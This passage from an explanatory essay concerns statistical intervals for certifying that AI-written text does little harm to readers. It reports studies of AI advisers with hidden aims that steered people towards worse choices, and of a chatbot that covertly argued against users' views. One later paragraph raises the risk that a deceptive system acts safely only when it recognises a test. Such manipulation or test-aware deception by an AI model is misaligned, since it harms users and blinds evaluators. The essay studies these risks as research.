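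*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If no harm is seen among the eight people in the small group, the exact upper bound on that group's rate of harm is 31%.

### Why a good simulator barely helps

Suppose the simulator flags 80% of the readers who will stop taking their medicine and only 1% of the others. Among 100,000 readers, its flags would fall like this:

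| | Harmed | Unharmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |

The squared correlation between flags and harm follows from the table:

Cov(Y, f) = 0.0008 − 0.001 × 0.01079 = 0.00079

Var(Y) = 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.0010

Var(f) = 0.01079 × 0.98921 = 0.0107

ρ² = 0.00079² / (0.0010 × 0.0107) = 0.058.

With a large auxiliary file, this increases the effective sample size by 6%, from 500 to about 531. The simulator flags most of the harmed readers, but 93% of the people it flags are unharmed, because unharmed readers are so much more common. At full weight (λ = 1), these false alarms would reduce the effective sample size from 500 to about 50.

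Most studies would not achieve even the 6%, because when no harm occurs in the sample, the estimated λ is zero and the flags contribute nothing. Fixing λ in advance at its best value, 0.074, does not solve the problem. With no harm in the sample, the standard interval would reflect only the variation in the flags, and its upper limit would typically be near 0.07%, below the true rate.

A simulator with a false alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1% would have a ρ² of about 0.36, which in theory makes 500 people as informative as about 775. The sample would still contain only 0.5 harmed readers on average, and it would give the researcher almost no evidence that the simulator was this good.

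### Extreme quantiles

When harm comes in degrees, a researcher may want to know how badly the text affects the readers it harms most. Suppose each reader's distress after reading is scored from 0 to 100, and the estimand is the 99.9th percentile, the score that only 1 reader in 1,000 exceeds. PPI tests a candidate value by estimating the share of readers at or below it, just as it does for the median. Near the 99.9th percentile, only about 0.1% of readers score above the candidate, and estimating such a small share raises the same difficulties as in the heart medicine example.

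Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their interval for a quantile has the right coverage as both the human sample and the file grow without limit. But with 500 people, the highest score in the sample exceeds the true 99.9th percentile only 39% of the time. For any candidate value above that score, the human data contain no variation, so the normal approximation fails as it did before.

Without further assumptions, the highest of 500 scores is a valid 95% upper bound only for percentiles up to about the 99.4th. This is equivalent to the 0.6% bound. For the 99.9th percentile, the only valid upper bound is the top of the scale.

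*On prediction-powered inference for quantile regression via convolution smoothing* (2026) improves PPI for quantiles that depend on people's characteristics. The direct method is hard to compute for these quantiles and can give unnecessarily wide intervals. Smoothing the sharp step at the quantile helps with both problems, but it can't make up for a lack of human responses in part of the scale.

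Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how likely the worst of a million queries is to draw an undesirable output from a language model, using a much smaller set of test queries. Its main method fits a straight line to the highest observed scores and assumes that more extreme scores would follow the same line. The forecasts were often accurate, but the paper warns that a test set may be too small to show how the extremes behave.

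For readers, the assumption could fail badly if the worst-affected are a separate group with an unusual vulnerability, because ordinary readers' scores can't then be used to estimate theirs. If distress instead varies smoothly across the population, the upper part of the sample may help estimate the 99.9th percentile.

### What does help

The most direct remedy is a larger human sample. If a text harms 0.1% of readers, a sample of 2,995 people has a 95% chance of including at least one who is harmed, so finding none rules out that rate with 95% confidence. If one person is harmed, ruling it out takes about 4,740 people. Even a much safer text can fail the test, since with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,995 includes at least one harmed reader about 26% of the time.

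Suitable intervals prevent false certainty, though they don't add information. For yes-or-no outcomes, Brown and colleagues recommend several alternatives to the standard interval. One is the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two cases with the outcome and two without it before applying the usual formula. With no harm among 500 readers, its upper limit is about 0.95%. On average, these alternatives contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Exact bounds are preferable for a safety claim because they contain it at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate is.

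For outcomes on a bounded scale, such as distress from 0 to 100, researchers can use intervals based on betting. A hypothetical gambler who doubts that the average outcome is m bets on one reader after another, at odds that would be fair if the average were m. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so if the gambler manages it, the researcher can reject m.

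If the gambler bets everything each time on the next reader being unharmed, every win multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m). After 500 unharmed readers, the money has grown by a factor of (1 − m)⁻⁵⁰⁰. This factor reaches 20 at m = 0.6%, which matches the exact bound. A single harmed reader would bankrupt this gambler, so practical methods bet only part of the money and adjust the amount as results come in.

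The intervals in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) adapt to low variance and lopsided data, both typical of rare harms. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) gives a version that is valid in small samples and becomes as narrow as the ordinary interval in large ones. The gambler's final money divided by the initial stake is an e-value, a measure of evidence against a claim. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) shows that any method based on e-values has a counterpart that uses predictions. A researcher can therefore combine a simulator with these intervals, but the false alarms will still limit the gain for a rare harm.

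Enriched sampling, which selects likely cases more often but with known probabilities, has a much larger effect. If the researcher tests 250 flagged and 250 unflagged people from the 100,000 readers in the table above, the sample should contain about 19 harmed readers, compared with an average of 0.5 in a random sample of the same size. After weighting each group by its size, the estimate has the same variance as one from about 1,200 people chosen at random.

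But the estimate is precise mainly about harm that the simulator predicts. The 20 harmed readers it didn't flag are so rare among unflagged readers that about 95% of samples would include none of them. The standard interval would then be too narrow, and overall it would contain the true rate in only about 78% of studies. If a sample of 250 unflagged readers shows no harm, the exact upper bound on the harm rate among unflagged readers is 1.2%, twice the bound from 500 people chosen at random. Enrichment therefore improves the estimate but leaves the researcher less able to rule out harm that the simulator misses.

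Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found this pattern in data on 142,404 credit card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. They checked 2.5% of the transactions and computed intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. When the transactions were chosen at random, the intervals did so 92.1% of the time, with or without predictions. With three methods that used a model to choose the transactions, they did so only 63% to 82% of the time. The model had given 39 of the frauds a fraud probability below 1%, and Wu and colleagues suspect that coverage was low partly because some samples missed these cases.

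*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports similar behaviour in tests of programs written by language models. Labelling ordinary random samples found no examples of most of the failures studied. Sampling from a more failure-prone model found more of them. But where that model produced few of the relevant failures, the reweighted estimates were far too low, or far too high when one rare failure happened to appear and dominated the result.

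Enrichment is safer when it relies on an established risk factor as well as the simulator's judgement. Suppose the harm from the heart medicine article occurs only among the 2% of readers who take the medicine. A rate of 0.1% among all readers then means a rate of 5% among these patients. Testing 59 patients gives the same 95% chance of seeing at least one case as testing 2,995 readers at random. If none of the 59 is harmed, the researcher can rule out a rate of 5% or more among patients with 95% confidence, but the result for all readers still depends on the assumption that nobody else is at risk.

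A study can observe harm only if harm occurs, so both designs would harm about three people on average if the rate were 0.1%. Enrichment concentrates that risk on vulnerable people, and testing 500 patients instead of 59 would harm about 25. If the harm is serious, exposing patients to the text at all is hard to justify. A researcher could instead ask patients about their intentions and correct the false claim immediately, but this measures something milder than the harm itself. Another option is to study patients who have already read the article, but then the researcher can't control who reads it. If some exposure is acceptable, betting intervals have an advantage because they remain valid when the researcher stops the study at the first sign of harm.

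## Can such an interval support a safety claim about text?

We can test a claim that an article is safe only if it specifies five things: the texts, the readers, the harm, the largest acceptable amount of that harm, and the confidence level. Suppose the news site introduces a program that answers readers' questions about medicines. One testable claim, at 95% confidence, would be that reading a given answer, rather than nothing, raises by at most 3 percentage points the share of the country's adults who get a set factual question about the medicine wrong. Statistics can't determine the 3-point limit, so someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable, preferably before seeing the results.

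### Choosing what to measure

An interval can be valid but measure the wrong harm. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers on everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Two kinds of adviser had a hidden aim of steering people towards a worse option, and they raised the odds that people preferred that option by a factor of five to eight. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A company that defined harm as dissatisfaction would have got a valid interval and a reassuring estimate, even though the advisers had steered people towards worse choices.

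Whether text appears harmful can also depend on whether a study measures belief or behaviour. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models that argued for the theory raised belief in it substantially, and participants rated them as more informative than the models that argued against it. But promoting the theory had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards.

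Whether an answer passes a safety threshold can also depend on when its effect is measured. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If effects on factual beliefs fade at a similar rate, an answer that raises errors by 5 points straight after reading would raise them by about 2 points a month later. It would fail a 3-point threshold if measured immediately but pass if measured after a month. In the same experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message from the same model, so a claim about the program's written answers would not cover a chat with it.

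### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Can a PPI interval support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm of one fixed text | This answer raises errors by at most 3 points on average | Yes |
| Average harm over a defined distribution of texts | The program's answers to last month's questions do so on average | Yes, if the researcher samples texts as well as readers |
| Harm of every text the system could write | No answer the program could write exceeds 3 points | No |
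| Harm to every reader | The answer misleads nobody | No |

For a single text, the main danger is concluding that it is safe because a study found no significant harm. Suppose 200 people read the answer, 200 read nothing, and 30% of each group get the question wrong. The difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −9 to +9 points, so the result is compatible with far more harm than the threshold allows.

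To support the claim, the researcher needs an upper bound below 3 points. The one-sided 95% bound, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, is 7.5 points here, or 6.9 with a simulator at a correlation of 0.4. If the answer does no harm on average, the study needs about 2,900 people per group for an 80% chance of a bound below 3 points, or about 2,600 with predictions at a correlation of 0.3.

### Averages over many texts

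A claim about the program's answers in general requires a random sample of answers. Responses to the same answer are clustered, meaning that they resemble each other more than responses to different answers do, because some answers are more misleading than others. If K answers each get m readers, the variance of the overall average is

τ²/K + σ²/(Km),

where τ² is the variance of the true error rate between answers and σ² is the variance between readers of the same answer. Adding readers shrinks only the second term.

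Suppose the share of readers who make an error averages 30% and has a standard deviation of 5 points across answers.

| Answers | Readers of each | Total readers | Standard error | As precise as this many readers with an answer each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.3 points | 400 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.4 points | 361 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 2.8 points | 273 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 5.5 points | 70 |
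| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 1.7 points | 696 |

With ten answers and 4,000 readers, a researcher who ignored the clustering would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 1.7, and the nominal 95% interval would contain the true average only about 59% of the time. To avoid this, the researcher can average the responses to each answer and then treat the ten averages as the data, although ten observations are too few for reliable power tuning.

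It is usually better to give each reader a different answer, since generating 400 answers with the program costs almost nothing. Each response then comes from a new text and a new reader, so the ordinary PPI formulas apply. A simulator can then improve precision by predicting differences between answers as well as between readers.

The condition that both samples come from the same population also applies to texts. The researcher should draw questions at random from those that users ask, and the auxiliary file should pair profiles with answers to questions drawn the same way. Questions chosen by the program's developers could be much easier.

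Sometimes the list of questions is fixed, as in the election audit. Emmenegger and colleagues treat such an evaluation set as the whole population, so their intervals apply only to that list, not to the questions people will ask next month. They also assume that each item has enough ratings for disagreement between annotators to be negligible. This would be a bad assumption for readers, because in the example above, with ten readers per answer, the noise they add to an answer's average has about eight times the variance of the real differences between answers.

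### An example from persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) estimated an average of this kind. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

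Because all participants had their own conversations, the design samples texts and readers together. A mixed-subjects version could add a simulator that predicts each person's final opinion under each chatbot, using only what was known before the study.

The gain from using predictions would probably be small. If the three groups were equally large, simply comparing two of them would give a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, which is larger than the estimated effect of covert persuasion. Adjusting for people's original opinions would lower the standard error to 0.026 if original and final opinions correlate at 0.8. Adding predictions that correlate at 0.3 with the remaining variation would lower it only to 0.025. The upper bound on the average effect would then be about 0.075 standard deviations, which would support a claim with a threshold of 0.1.

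The result depends heavily on how people encounter persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of comparable effects outside studies.

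Velez and colleagues suggest that experiments overstate the risk by assigning people to openly persuasive conversations, which chatbots can't force on users. This is plausible given how people use chatbots now, but their habits can change. If one user in ten had an openly persuasive conversation with the effect measured in the study, and the rest experienced only covert persuasion, the average effect would roughly double, from 0.034 to 0.067 standard deviations.

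### Every text and every reader

Checking each of 10,000 answers with 400 readers would take 4 million responses, which would cost $20 million at $5 each. Each interval would still extend about 4.5 points either side of the estimate, and about 500 of the 10,000 intervals would miss the true value even if the researcher did everything correctly. To keep the chance of any miss below 5% at the same width, the researcher would need about 2,170 readers per answer, or nearly 22 million responses. A simulator with a correlation of 0.4 would reduce both response counts by 16%.

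Even this would cover only 10,000 answers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. Recalibrating the simulator across texts doesn't solve this, because each text still needs its own human responses.

Random sampling can support a weaker claim about the share of harmful answers. If a researcher tested 2,995 random answers and knew that none exceeded the harm threshold, the 95% upper bound on the share of all answers that exceed it would be 0.1%. Testing each answer with 400 readers would take about 1.2 million responses and would still only estimate each answer's harm. A program that writes a million answers a day could produce 1,000 harmful ones and stay within that bound.

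Such an interval cannot show that an answer misleads nobody. As the previous section explains, a sample can only bound how common a harm is, and no one can observe the same person both with and without the text.

### What guaranteed safe AI asks for

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much stricter standard, in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

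They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The last column of the table shows roughly where a PPI study of the medicine program would fall.

| Component | Lower grades | Higher grades | PPI study |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 4: models formally verified against the laws of physics | 1 for the simulator, though the interval does not depend on its accuracy |
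| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: human judges' intuitions | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | 3: a hand-written rule for one limited property |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | About 3: tests drawn at random from a template |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 9, the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, can't exceed the stated bound. A 95% interval doesn't meet that standard because it misses the true value in one study out of 20, and the usual version relies on a large-sample approximation. An exact interval would remove the approximation, but it could still miss the true value in 5% of studies.

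The framework also accepts a weaker guarantee when nothing better is available. This is an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm that converges on a correct bound as computing power grows. PPI estimates also converge, but they need more human responses to do so, and they converge on an average. The methods at level 6 would test every possible input if they ran forever.

On the other hand, a PPI interval rests on the responses of real people, while a proof about simulated readers depends on the simulation being accurate. That dependence is the main objection to the framework. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs concern a simplified model of the world, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that they still leave the problem of showing that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues note that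 if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1%, that bound is about 61% for a 50-turn conversation.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours and having a verifier check the specification for each one.

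It is hard to see how this would work for readers of open-ended text. A set wide enough to be certainly correct would include people who misunderstand almost any sentence, so no answer would pass. One commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would produce such a model of human psychology. But *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model used for safety has to include the human social world, because AI affects it as much as the physical one.

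Ammann accepts much of this. She does not consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, and she thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in aggregate. An average over many readers is such a case, so a PPI interval could supply one part of a larger world model, such as "between 25% and 33% of readers will believe the claim". The final guarantee would have to include the chance that the interval is wrong. With ten independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%.

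### What the interval certifies, and for how long

A valid interval is not evidence that the simulator is good, because PPI would give one even if the simulator predicted 0.7 for every reader. A company therefore can't "validate" a simulator with PPI on one article and then use it alone on the next. The simulator that was 12 points too high for the first article might be 12 points too low for the second, and the company could only find this out from people who have read the second. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that even accurate predictions are not enough to make a system safe, because errors elsewhere, such as in how the system evaluates or acts on predictions, can also lead to unsafe decisions.

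Researchers may be most tempted to skip the human sample when a text might do serious harm. Hullman and colleagues describe proposals to check that a simulator matches human results in one setting, then use it for studies that would be too risky with people, such as new versions of the Stanford prison experiment. PPI can't be used in such studies because it needs human responses to correct the predictions.

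The interval also describes a particular system at a particular time. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so an estimate for one model is weak evidence about its replacement. A small change in instructions can also change the result. When Costello and colleagues told models to give only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

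Readers also change. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people saw before talking to a persuasive model. If such warnings became common, an older interval would overstate the harm. Changes in people can also make a system more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without failure, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles (the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of three per million). Human drivers might then drive more aggressively around such vehicles, and the estimate would no longer apply.

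A change in how the site selects texts can be harder to notice. Suppose the true error rate averages 30% across the program's draft answers, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The simulator's prediction for each draft has an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher tests random drafts and finds that the simulator needs no correction on average. The site then has the program write 100 drafts for each question and publishes the one with the lowest predicted error rate. The published answers' predicted error rate averages about 12%, but their true rate averages about 21%.

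The selection made the answers better, but the old correction no longer applies, because the simulator tends to underestimate the harm of the selected drafts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss: a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. To support a claim about published answers, the researcher has to sample from the answers that were selected.

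### Are averages the right evidence?

One argument for relying on averages is that society already does so for other products. Regulators approve medicines that harm some patients, relying largely on trials that compare group averages. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin in advance and test whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than that margin. The 3-point threshold works the same way, but the comparison is with reading nothing. After approval, regulators collect reports of side effects too rare for the trials to detect. If they required proof that a product would never harm anybody, they could approve no medicine, and no newspaper would meet that standard either.

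Critics can reply that a tablet has the same contents for every patient, while an AI system can change what it writes for each reader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human experts came from presenting large amounts of information quickly, and in a live conversation it can do this in response to each objection. But adaptation alone doesn't prevent researchers from estimating an average effect. The covert chatbot also tailored its arguments to what each person already believed, and randomly assigning people to it still produced an estimate.

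A system that behaves differently during a study is a more serious problem. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system might recognise a test environment and act safely only there. The human sample would then contain accurate responses to texts milder than those ordinary users receive, and the PPI formulas would not reveal the difference. Sampling from real use, with no sign to the system that a study is under way, reduces this risk but can't exclude it.

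Averages also hide rare and severe harms, as the previous section showed, so the comparison with medicine supports using them only as one part of the evidence. Drug trials also count serious side effects separately, so that a benefit to many patients doesn't conceal them. Monitoring is likely to work less well for text than for drugs, because it depends on people noticing harm. A patient usually notices a rash, but most people whom the misaligned advisers steered towards worse choices still called the advisers helpful. A site that waited for complaints could miss most of the harm, so it would have to keep testing random samples of readers and look separately for severe cases.

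An average with an upper bound seems a reasonable basis for a decision about mild, common harms from a system that people can test under realistic conditions. It is the wrong main target when the harms are severe or when the system may be trying to pass the test.

### A claim the evidence would support

Suppose the researcher draws 3,000 questions about medicines at random from those users asked in March. For each one, a randomly chosen adult reads the program's answer and then answers a set factual question, and another adult answers the same factual question without reading anything. The error rates are 30.5% and 30.0%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference is 2.45 points from the human responses alone, and 2.36 with predictions that have a correlation of 0.3. The site could then publish this claim:

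> Version 3 of the program answered questions drawn at random from those that users asked in March. We estimate with one-sided 95% confidence that reading one answer, rather than nothing, raises the share of adults who get a set factual question wrong immediately afterwards by at most 2.4 percentage points on average. This assumes that adults who declined to take part would have responded like those who did. The estimate does not cover individual answers or readers, particular groups, conversations, later effects, or rare and serious harms. It applies only while the program, its instructions, its users and the mix of questions stay the same. We will repeat the study within six months.
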